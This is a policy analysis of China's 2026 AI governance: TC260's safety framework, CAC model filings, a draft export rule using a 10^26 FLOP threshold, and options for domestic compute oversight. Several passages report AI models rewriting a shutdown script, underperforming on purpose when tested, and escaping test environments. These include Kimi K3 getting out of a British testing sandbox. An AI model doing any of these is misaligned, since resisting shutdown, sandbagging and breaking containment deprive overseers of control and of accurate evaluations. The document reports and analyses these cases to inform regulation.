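TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer deals only with the future. It cites industry reports of models that rewrote a shutdown script to keep working, performed badly on purpose once they recognised a test, or broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. In the preface, the committee warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and asks whether the speed and direction of progress could slip beyond human control.

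The committee is fairly even-handed about open models. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot fix a fault in every copy. But closed models are hard for outsiders to audit, and their makers alone set the rules. This position also suits China's industry, since Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights and the leading American companies don't.

TC260 adds more new material on agents than on any other topic. It sorts their risks into misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. An appendix sets out how to manage an agent over its lifetime. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, compares this approach to personnel management, because each agent gets its own identity and as few permissions as possible, needs human approval for dangerous operations, and loses its credentials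 when it is taken out of service.

The framework's risk list treats compute chiefly as something to protect. The committee worries that attackers could hijack a training job, steal a model's weights or waste computing resources, and that foreign export controls could cut off the supply of chips. Risk grades depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The intelligence criterion could one day become a capability threshold, but the amount of compute used in training is not among the criteria.

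None of the three versions is legally binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that version 3.0 is not mandatory law, but called it a ruler that regulators could measure companies against (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). A developer that soon needs the CAC's approval might well feel pressure to follow a document written under the CAC's guidance.

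Binding requirements may come first for agents. In a joint policy issued in May 2026, the CAC, NDRC and MIIT named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that officials are now drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group, said would be the first in the world. The standard could make parts of the framework mandatory, though probably the practical ones. TC260's 90-page report on agents dealt mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, according to AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

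### Could Beijing add capability tests?

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. The CAC could probably add such tests to the filing system with little new law. The Interim Measures require a security assessment without defining it. The definition is in a standard that TC260 can revise, and TC260 has already described the relevant dangers in its frameworks. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that can't launch without approval has little choice but to follow it. Last year's revision of the Cybersecurity Law also added an article on AI that stresses monitoring and assessing risks, so officials could cite a statute in support of the tests.

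The filing system has also expanded before to cover new kinds of service. The seven phone services were filed under the same 2023 Measures as website chatbots, even though their models run on the phone itself. So was a service for human-like interaction, one of the 133 services that the Cyberspace Administration of China accepted in September and October. Adding more questions for the dozen or so companies with the most capable models looks like a modest step by comparison.

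It is unclear whether the CAC has the people to judge the answers. Wang Zhiwei, an official at its data and technology centre, said in September that regular professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails (CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). If the regulator has gaps there, it is unlikely to be good at the harder task of determining what a model can do when it has tools, time and perhaps a reason to hide its abilities.

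It wouldn't have to do the job alone, however. An official from a CAC research institute told CNR that assessment should combine companies' own tests with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. China has some outside expertise. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of leading models for cyberattack, biological and deception risks in 2025. A few good teams might be enough if only the most capable models needed this kind of assessment, so I doubt that a lack of expertise would be a permanent obstacle.

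The CAC's focus on content could be harder to change. Its earlier extensions added new kinds of product but no new kinds of danger. Testing whether a model refuses requests also doesn't measure what it is capable of. A model that refuses 95 per cent of forbidden requests may still be very good at hacking once a user has removed its safeguards, which is fairly easy with open weights. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. None of the 31 risks in the 2024 standard would have led a Chinese examiner to look for that behaviour.

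Political priorities may be shifting, though. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India. Such statements from senior figures give officials a reason to test models for this behaviour.

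Better tests would still come too late for some accidents. The models in TC260's example broke into outside systems during testing, before any public launch. If that happened at a Chinese developer, the company would not yet have had to file anything. A developer whose filing is rejected keeps the weights, can go on using them internally and might publish them abroad, which the 2026 draft export rule is meant to cover. The CAC could not create a new duty to report before training by revising a test standard, because Article 2 exempts development without a public service.

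Officials might get some of the same information informally. A company that expects to need approval for its next chatbot has good reason to answer when an official asks what it is training and where. This would work best with companies that have large consumer businesses in China, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, and worst with a laboratory that never intends to release its model to the Chinese public.

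## The 2026 draft export rule with a training-compute threshold

A developer that never offers its model to the Chinese public can give the weights to a customer abroad without filing with the CAC. A rule that MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed on 16 October 2026 would require some of these developers to get a licence first. The proposal, MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026), would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, and one entry covers models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

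China has revised this catalogue regularly since 2001. It bans the export of some technologies and requires companies to get a licence to export those on a much longer restricted list, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 edition. China added two AI technologies, for user interfaces and for personalised recommendations, to the restricted list in 2020, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the first Trump administration had just threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets. The change gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

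### The draft and the duty already in force

The new catalogue entries are still a draft, and the two ministries took comments on them until 15 November. But the announcement also created a duty to register exports of the same 40 technologies. That duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it.

A company must register on MOFCOM's website before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity take over the technology's owner. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice. In the registration, the company identifies itself and the recipient and gives the destination, technology, intended use and expected value of the deal. The requirement also covers exports that had begun before 16 October but were not complete.

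The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns companies against treating the listed technologies as already banned or restricted. Under the announcement, companies register but don't have to wait for an official's approval before exporting, and no penalty is named for failing to register. In principle, a company could therefore register and export a technology that the final catalogue will ban. This would be risky because the Foreign Trade Law lets MOFCOM temporarily ban or restrict a technology outside the catalogue if the State Council agrees.

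ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. MOFCOM similarly said it wanted to learn how much demand there was for these exports and to guard against risks in the meantime.

The clause on foreign takeovers closes a gap exposed by Manus, a Chinese AI-agent start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. MOFCOM reviewed the deal, and a security review led by the NDRC then forced the companies to undo it. ChinaTalk expects that a similar deal would in future need an export licence, so moving the head office abroad would no longer put a company's technology beyond Beijing's reach.

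Two days after the comment period ended, Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg, still described the rule as a draft.

### Which AI technologies the draft lists

The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require licences for 17. In his newsletter, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says the bans cover AI that is good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself. They also cover models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and advanced agents for military, government or critical infrastructure systems.

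The licence requirement for large models applies to their "core technology", which includes the weights, important checkpoints saved during training, source code, architecture designs and methods for making training or use more efficient. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it is at a "global leading level", which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten.

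A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times describes a narrower rule, which covers a model only if it was also trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. This is probably a misreading, because Colville and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate reason for needing a licence. The law firm adds that a model can qualify for an exception to the entry on training data, for example because no more than 0.1 per cent of that data was important data, and still need a licence because of its size or training compute.

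Another entry covers high-performance technology for computing clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. It applies to exports of know-how and doesn't require anyone to report a cluster inside China. The draft also restricts exports of designs for AI chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced processes.

### Why one test was not enough

A rough formula gives the computing work in a training run:

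training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the model multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

The word "active" matters because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on any one token. This saves computing power, which they are short of. For example, training a model with 2 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would meet the size test but fall short of the compute test by a factor of 11. To reach 10^26 FLOP without changing the design, its developer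 would need more than 330 trillion tokens.

Two real models show a similar gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, judging by its name. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and the company trained it on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). The table assumes 30 trillion tokens for every model, so its FLOP figures are not estimates of what the two companies used.

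| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP with 30 trillion tokens | Size test | Compute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative mixture-of-experts model | 2 trillion | 50 billion | 9 × 10^24 | Meets it | Misses by a factor of 11 |
| The same model with every parameter active | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^26 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1.7 × 10^25 | Meets it | Misses by a factor of 6 |
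| Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion | 17 billion | 3.1 × 10^24 | Misses by a factor of 7 | Misses by a factor of 33 |

The largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by ChinaTalk. As of 20 October, no Chinese model on the market was thought to have reached the threshold of 10^26. The estimate is rough because developers often publish a model's parameters without saying how many tokens they used. The formula also leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its results, and these can add a lot of computation. Even so, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of five for the largest known run to reach the threshold.

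The size test, by contrast, already covers some models. ChinaTalk, again using Epoch AI's data, counts four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.AI have no models that large, but all have models near or above 1 trillion and could pass 2 trillion with their next releases. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

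ChinaTalk argues that parameter count is a better guide than training compute to which Chinese models are the most advanced, but that it is easier to manipulate. A developer could choose to stop at 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid needing a licence. The model would lose little ability, since total parameters and ability are only loosely related.

The ranking test would cover such a model if it performed well. It could also cover many others, because a model can qualify on overall performance, skill in a particular field, number of users worldwide, safety or training efficiency. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and rankings often disagree. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, is the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and could qualify on usage alone despite its modest size.

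A test based on rankings has odd effects. A model might need a licence because a competitor withdrew and moved it from eleventh place to tenth. A model ranked in the top ten for safety would need a licence, while a less safe model of the same size might not. A company can calculate a model's parameter count and training compute well before release, but it can't be sure how popular the model will become.

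The cluster threshold is closer to current Chinese practice than the training threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Under the earlier assumptions for the Ascend 950DT, 10,000 chips would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^25 in 90 days, slightly more than the largest known Chinese training run. China Telecom's cluster of 8,192 chips falls just short of the threshold, so state companies are building clusters near the size at which exporting the underlying technology would need a licence.

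### An American number

The 10^26 threshold comes from the United States. The Biden administration used it in its 2023 executive order on AI and again in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of the most advanced American model weights. In a leaked draft, officials argued that the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, would make it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know*. California's AI safety law uses the same threshold.

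Chinese officials had easy access to the American rule. CCID, a research institute under MIIT, published a translation, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), which it hoped would help the relevant government departments, and a MOFCOM website hosts it. The ministry has said only that its proposal refers to common international practice. That is consistent with the drafters having copied the American threshold but doesn't establish that they did.

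China's draft uses an export threshold that the United States designed for its AI Diffusion Rule but never enforced. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it on 16 November 2026, in the same document as its new controls on remote access to chips, according to unwire.hk's *美國堵中國遠程租用 AI 算力漏洞 新加坡等 5 國晶片出口須申請許可* (2026).

The Chinese draft would also treat publishing a model's weights as an export, although it offers an easier way to get permission. The American rule controlled only closed weights, meaning those that a developer keeps private.

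### What counts as an export

The draft controls the movement of technology out of China but doesn't regulate training. A company in Shanghai could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the threshold, and would need no licence under the draft if it kept the weights in China. China would need a different rule to make crossing the threshold trigger a duty domestically.

The same company could sell access to its model worldwide. Foreign customers who use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface don't receive the technology, so MOFCOM doesn't count this as an export. It also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, but doesn't define the word. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to assume that a model qualifies just because they market it for phones or laptops.

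The company would need a licence to send the full weights to a customer in Germany for use on the customer's own servers, even if it kept the intellectual property. Copying the weights to a data centre that it ran itself in Malaysia would also be an export, but MOFCOM has promised automatic licences for such cases. The ministry is therefore concerned with who controls the weights once they have left the country.

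A foreign criminal can use a Chinese chatbot to help break into computers without having the model's weights. One reason to treat chatbot access differently from access to the weights is that the developer can block a user's account but can do nothing about a copy of the model on someone else's machine. However, the draft does not require the developer to watch for criminal users.

### Who classifies, who licenses and who checks

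Companies judge for themselves whether they must register, according to MOFCOM's answers to journalists, which the technology news site IT Home (2026) published in full. They can ask the two ministries if they are unsure.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer would struggle to hide that it meets the size test, because anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters. Rankings are also public. Training compute is harder to check because the formula requires the number of training tokens, which the weights don't show, as well as the number of active parameters, which they do. MOFCOM would have to rely on the developer's figure, ask for its training records or compare its account with data centre records. None of the ministry's published explanations mentions the national monitoring platforms.

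Provincial governments would probably handle most of the licences. Under the existing procedure for restricted technologies, a company applies to its province's commerce department, which reviews the application with the local science department. Zhejiang would deal with Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the city of Beijing with Moonshot and Z.AI. These governments also promote these companies and probably have little experience checking claims about training compute. However, the registration forms go straight to MOFCOM's national system, so the ministry can find out about a deal without waiting for a province to report it.

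Publishing weights for anyone to download would normally qualify for an automatic licence. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes MOFCOM as saying that companies could make such exports almost as soon as they report them. Technology that is already public, including weights and published research, would not need a licence. As ChinaTalk points out, this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

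It isn't clear how an automatic licence would work. Colville notes that China has used automatic licences for imports of goods since 2004, usually with a wait of ten working days, but has no established procedure for exports of technology. A ten-day wait would be a minor nuisance to a developer. Because open models are an important part of China's AI strategy, he expects open releases to continue much as before, with MOFCOM mostly monitoring them. But he warns that the ministries could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release. China's controls on rare earths disrupted world supply because MOFCOM was slow to process ordinary licences.

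A release by DeepSeek shows how hard it is to tell what the rules cover. On 20 October, four days after the announcement, the company published DeepInfer, a system that makes AI models run more efficiently. DeepInfer is not a model, but the draft restricts efficiency methods that belong to a covered model, and DeepInfer supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Colville thinks there is a case that DeepInfer would need a licence if MOFCOM accepts OpenRouter's ranking. The release may also have fallen under the registration duty, which was already in force. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. Neither Colville nor ChinaTalk knew whether DeepSeek had cleared the release with officials.

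Foreign users also face uncertainty. Companies in India run DeepSeek and Alibaba models on their own servers, and Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the rule could affect which future versions they can get. Models they have already downloaded would stay on their servers, whatever MOFCOM decides.

### What developers did before and after the announcement

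The companies knew well before October that new controls were likely. Reuters reported on 7 July that MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and other developers to discuss export controls on closed and open models. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter American chip controls, summarises the report in *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The ministry was considering simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring for stronger ones. It also discussed tougher criminal penalties for distillation, the training of a model on answers from someone else's model.

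Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the ministry had consulted AI and semiconductor companies about model weights, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). All three appear in the October draft. MOFCOM has since confirmed that it consulted major companies in advance but did not name them.

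Several developers then changed how they release models. Ding and Anderson describe the following steps:

| Developer | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3's weights | August, after the July meetings and before the draft |
| Tencent | Removed some hacking abilities from Hy4 before release | November, after the draft |
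| Moonshot | Took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reported in November |
| Alibaba | Launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights | Reported in November |

The draft may have influenced Tencent and Moonshot. Automatic licences are meant for restricted technologies, and a model with strong hacking abilities could fall under one of the bans instead. Weakening those abilities would be a sensible way to keep the right to publish. But Ding and Anderson quote no developer who gives the draft as the reason, and there were other reasons. Security researchers said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot was also embarrassed when Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said this month that models would soon be able to do real harm with their cyber skills and later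 with their knowledge of biology.

Z.AI's review can't have been a response to the October text. But the company had taken part in the July talks, so it may have been preparing for a rule it knew was coming. Or it may have been worried about what its model could do, as American developers were about theirs.

The case that the draft led companies to stop publishing weights is weakest for Alibaba. If publishing weights gets automatic approval, the draft gives a company little reason to stop, unless the company doubts that approval will really be automatic. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, since customers who can't download the model have to pay for access. Some developers are still publishing weights. Anyone can download Xing4.1-Preview, for example, though it is far below the size and compute thresholds.

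### Safety, industry and state security

MOFCOM says the AI controls are about safety. It warns that non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and says it wants AI to remain under human control. The draft's bans support this explanation, because they cover technology for malicious code, escape from test environments and self-replication, which are among the dangers that AI safety researchers worry about most. The draft would ban these exports outright, with no automatic licence for open release.

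It is harder to see how the three tests for large models relate to safety. Number of users and training efficiency measure commercial success, and a model is not dangerous merely because it is large. The other entries also suggest aims other than safety. The 40 technologies include chip designs, gene therapies and 12 kinds of solar technology. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, called the draft "more than routine maintenance" and noted that it targets industries in which China has a growing edge. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue in recent years as a list of technologies that the rest of the world depends on and that Beijing can therefore use as leverage.

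Other entries are mainly about state security. The draft restricts translation systems for languages spoken in China, including minority languages, and bans exports of especially accurate systems for detecting faked content in data that crosses the border. Charles Li, an analyst at the cybersecurity company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees the hacking abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets. On that view, the ban on exporting them would keep them in China, where the state could still use them.

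These aims are compatible, and Chinese leaders don't clearly separate them. In a 2020 speech, Xi Jinping described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security. Stopping the export of a model that can break into power stations protects foreigners whatever Beijing's motive. The aims diverge when a model is commercially valuable but not especially dangerous, or when China wants to share a risky one with a friendly government. MOFCOM has promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for joint projects and technology sharing. Its first decisions on such requests, and on open models with more than 2 trillion parameters, will be better evidence of its priorities than the explanation it gave in October.

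## What a domestic training-compute threshold would require

A domestic threshold would apply when a company trains a model, even if the weights never leave China. No Chinese law sets such a threshold. The closest thing is an unofficial draft of a national AI law that circulated among legal scholars in March 2024.

The draft *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed extra duties for "critical AI". This category includes foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on) that have reached "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". The clause gives no number for any of these measures and doesn't specify whether a model has to reach the level on all three. If it does, no model could qualify before release, because an unreleased model has hardly any users.

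Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts the Chinese scholars' draft among the measures that tie extra scrutiny to training compute, and describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard. The draft does tie scrutiny to compute, but it leaves the threshold for officials to choose.

The draft's checks would also come rather late. A provider would have seven working days to register after officials told it that its AI was critical. Developers would have to assess the risks at least once a year, themselves or through an outside firm, so a 100-day training run could begin and end between two assessments. Another article would require developers of "general AI" to assess safety regularly and report the results. The article defines general AI as having broad cognitive abilities useful in several fields, which fits most of today's chatbots, but it doesn't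 mention compute.

The law's exemptions would weaken a threshold more than its lack of a specific number does. The law would not apply to scientific research or to free and open-source AI, and the Central Military Commission would regulate military AI separately. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the weights of leading models. If officials treated open weights as open source, many of the models a threshold is meant to cover would be exempt.

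Where the law applied, officials could question staff, copy records, inspect sites and, with approval, seize equipment used illegally. The maximum fine would be 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, compared with 100,000 yuan today for failing to file an algorithm. Developers would also have to keep logs of their development work, which would help inspectors reconstruct a training run.

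*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, another proposal by scholars, would create a system of licences and registration based on a negative list. Activities on the list would need permission, while others would face lighter rules. Officials could put a threshold into such a law by adding large training runs to the list.

### The legislation Beijing has announced

On 3 November 2026, the NDRC promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its innovation department, also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI and legislation to "safeguard" data, computing power and algorithms, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

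The Chinese verb that Wang used, 保障, can mean protecting something or guaranteeing its supply. The second meaning fits the other evidence better. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the State Council's legislative agenda for 2026 lists computing power alongside data property rights and supply-chain security. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a newsletter from the firm AFD China published on Mondaq, likewise calls for legislation to help data, algorithms and computing power circulate efficiently. A law of this kind might make it easier for a start-up to rent chips without requiring it to report how it uses them.

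Life-cycle standards are a more promising place for a threshold, since a model's life cycle includes training. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* describes the planned rules as covering development through operation. Wang said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but he also offered transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment under looser rules. Neither account mentions an amount of compute.

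The law may take a while. Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng called comprehensive AI legislation a priority at a press conference reported in Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*, and six months later the NDRC was still promising to speed it up.

### What existing law allows

The amended Cybersecurity Law is the most obvious basis for an earlier rule. Its new provision on AI took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). Ministries could cite the provision, but it doesn't require developers to report anything.

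Officials could also designate a very large AI cluster as critical information infrastructure under the same law. The operator would then have to get the cluster's security assessed every year. But the assessment is meant to protect the cluster from attackers, so a well-guarded cluster could pass even while training a dangerous model.

The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, gives officials much stronger powers, but mostly once something has gone wrong. During an emergency, governments can restrict the use of equipment, close premises and halt business activities that might make the harm worse. China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. Officials would have good grounds to shut down a data centre if a model escaped during training and began attacking hospitals, but a weaker case for stopping a training run just because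 it was very large.

The law also covers prevention and early warning, so officials could perhaps cite it when asking companies about planned training runs. That would stretch a law written mainly for floods, fires and epidemics.

The ethics rules that MIIT and other departments proposed in 2025 may be the best existing basis for advance notice, because they apply to research as well as public services. According to Geopolitechs, the draft requires organisations to register and report regularly on a national platform, and penalises violations. Officials could add planned training compute to the registration form. But a ministry's own rules usually carry only small fines, so a large penalty would need a statute.

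### How large a run would be

A developer that wants to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) = 1.16 × 10^19 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster needs a nominal speed of 1.16 × 10^19 ÷ 0.4 = 2.9 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 29,000 PFLOPS. That is 1.5 per cent of China's intelligent computing capacity in March 2026.

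The table shows the same calculation for other thresholds. Each chip is assumed to run at 0.8 PFLOPS, roughly the 16-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and to draw 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

| Training compute | Speed needed for 100 days | Share of national capacity | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 PFLOPS | 0.15% | 3,600 | 5.4 MW |
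| 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the largest known Chinese run | 5,800 PFLOPS | 0.3% | 7,200 | 11 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 PFLOPS | 1.5% | 36,000 | 54 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 PFLOPS | 15% | 362,000 | 540 MW |

A cluster of 10,000 such chips would deliver 8,000 PFLOPS and take 362 days to reach 10^26. Few developers would wait that long, since better chips and algorithms would make the model outdated before it was finished. A 10^26 threshold would therefore apply to companies that can assemble tens of thousands of chips for a single job, probably a small group that Beijing already knows.

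A training run using 1.5 per cent of national capacity would hardly show in the national total, which grew by ten times that amount between March and June. Officials need figures for individual sites and customers to find such a run.

A threshold of 10^26 would currently cover no known Chinese model, while one of 10^25 would cover the largest. The lower threshold would be more useful now but harder to police, because a 5-megawatt data centre is fairly ordinary and many more companies could rent 3,600 chips than 36,000.

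Officials would also have to define what counts as training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard, and that most estimates count only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a broad collection of data. They leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. Chinese developers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning could stay below a threshold defined this way while using far more compute than is counted.

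A further problem is that developers increasingly train with 8-bit arithmetic, while China's official statistics use 16-bit speeds. If a cluster listed at 29,000 PFLOPS has chips that run twice as fast at 8-bit precision, it might finish the run in 50 days. An inspector who relied on the listed speed could underestimate a developer's training compute by half.

### A rule in five steps

Under the domestic regulation Belfield proposes, developers first notify the government, data centres then report on usage, and independent testers examine the model before release. A complete rule in China would need roughly the following.

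| Step | What China has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before training | MIIT-led ethics registration; the CAC's filing system for public services | A duty to declare planned FLOP before the run starts |
| Report from the data centre | MIIT's platform and register; Xiamen's customer records | A national duty to name large customers, including users of private clusters |
| Check against usage and power data | The Shenzhen platform; energy inspectors; state grid companies | A body with the authority to combine their data |
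| Safety test | The CAC, TC260's standard and state laboratories | A required test of dangerous capabilities before internal use |
| Order to stop | Emergency powers; control of state operators; informal guidance | An express power to halt a run before it causes harm |

The notice could be short. The developer would give the number of active parameters and training tokens, the total FLOP it expected to use, the data centres involved and the start date. A developer booking 36,000 chips would already have these figures from planning the run. If a smaller run grew past the threshold, the developer would have to notify officials before continuing.

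Belfield expects such notices to develop into risk assessments and eventually official approval for each training run, as some countries require for risky biological experiments. China could stop at notification, as MOFCOM has so far done with its registration of technology exports.

The government would also have to choose which agency would receive developers' reports. MIIT has the closest links to data centres and the CAC has the most experience with models, but neither has clear authority over training. The scholars' draft would leave supervision with several departments under a coordinating body, so a developer might have to explain the same training run to each of them. A single office shared by MIIT and the CAC would work better, if the two could agree on who ran it.

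Data centre reports would guard against a developer that didn't report its own training run. The operator would report every customer using more than, say, 1,000 PFLOPS for more than a week. To avoid being reported, a developer would have to spread a 10^26 FLOP run over about 30 data centres. Xiamen already collects the necessary details, so the obstacle is legal rather than technical. The rule would have to cover companies that own their clusters, which MIIT's programme for public computing resources doesn't.

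Belfield proposes giving auditors anonymised reports to protect commercial secrets. Anonymity makes it harder to add up one developer's compute use across several places, unless each customer keeps the same code everywhere. Xiamen's reports use companies' official codes, which solves that problem but reduces customers' privacy. The central government would probably accept this, but developers might not want officials in several cities to know when they are training a new model.

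Officials would then compare the developer's declaration with independent measurements. The Shenzhen platform has workload data from sites with about 72 per cent of national capacity, and the state-owned grid companies have electricity readings for almost every large customer. In 100 days, the 54-megawatt cluster in the table would use 54 × 24 × 100 = 129,600 megawatt-hours. If its owner declared a run of only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, officials would expect the cluster to have used about 26,000 megawatt-hours.

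A fivefold discrepancy would justify a visit but wouldn't prove that the developer had lied, because failed runs, small experiments and chatbots also use electricity. Data centres with their own solar plants would need separate meters, since the grid company measures only part of their consumption.

Belfield also describes a more direct method based on cryptographic challenges, in which an auditor sends a small computing task to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run, though the auditor doesn't learn what it is computing. The method requires a list of the chips and a way to reach them, so it would miss any that their owner never declared, such as smuggled ones.

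Safety tests would have to begin while the model was still training. Developers regularly save checkpoints, and testers could examine one after each quarter of the planned compute had been used. The existing filing test comes just before public launch and mostly concerns what a chatbot says. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), Chinese authorities have begun building a new safety benchmark for large models that covers concerns including data leaks and hallucinations. Testing for those problems would do little to reveal whether a half-trained model could hack into a power station.

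Stopping a training run is technically easy. The operator saves a checkpoint, shuts down the job, and can resume later with little lost except time. An official who halts a run by mistake therefore does limited damage, although leaving 36,000 chips idle while waiting for a decision is expensive.

The scholars' draft would let provincial or national authorities appoint another company to run a computing centre if serious risks arose in its operation, but the stated purpose of this power is to keep the centre working. A better clause would let the regulator suspend a training run if the developer had given no notice, refused a test or failed one, and would set a deadline for review.

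In practice, Beijing could stop most training runs through its authority over the companies, even without a clause granting that power. A clause would still be useful because officials would know when they were expected to use the power.

### How developers could get round it

A developer could split the work among several sites. Twelve data centres with 3,000 chips each would provide enough compute for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, and each would draw only about 4.5 megawatts. If the threshold applied to each building, all twelve would fall well below it. If it applied to the developer's total, splitting the run would be illegal, and the data centre reports would reveal it as long as the developer rented under its own name. Shell companies would make the run harder to detect. So would training a model to 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then continuing under a new name, unless the rule added the two stages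 together.

Splitting a training run across sites still looks like a manageable problem for a government that can see the state telecom companies' network contracts, because the sites would need fast lines between them.

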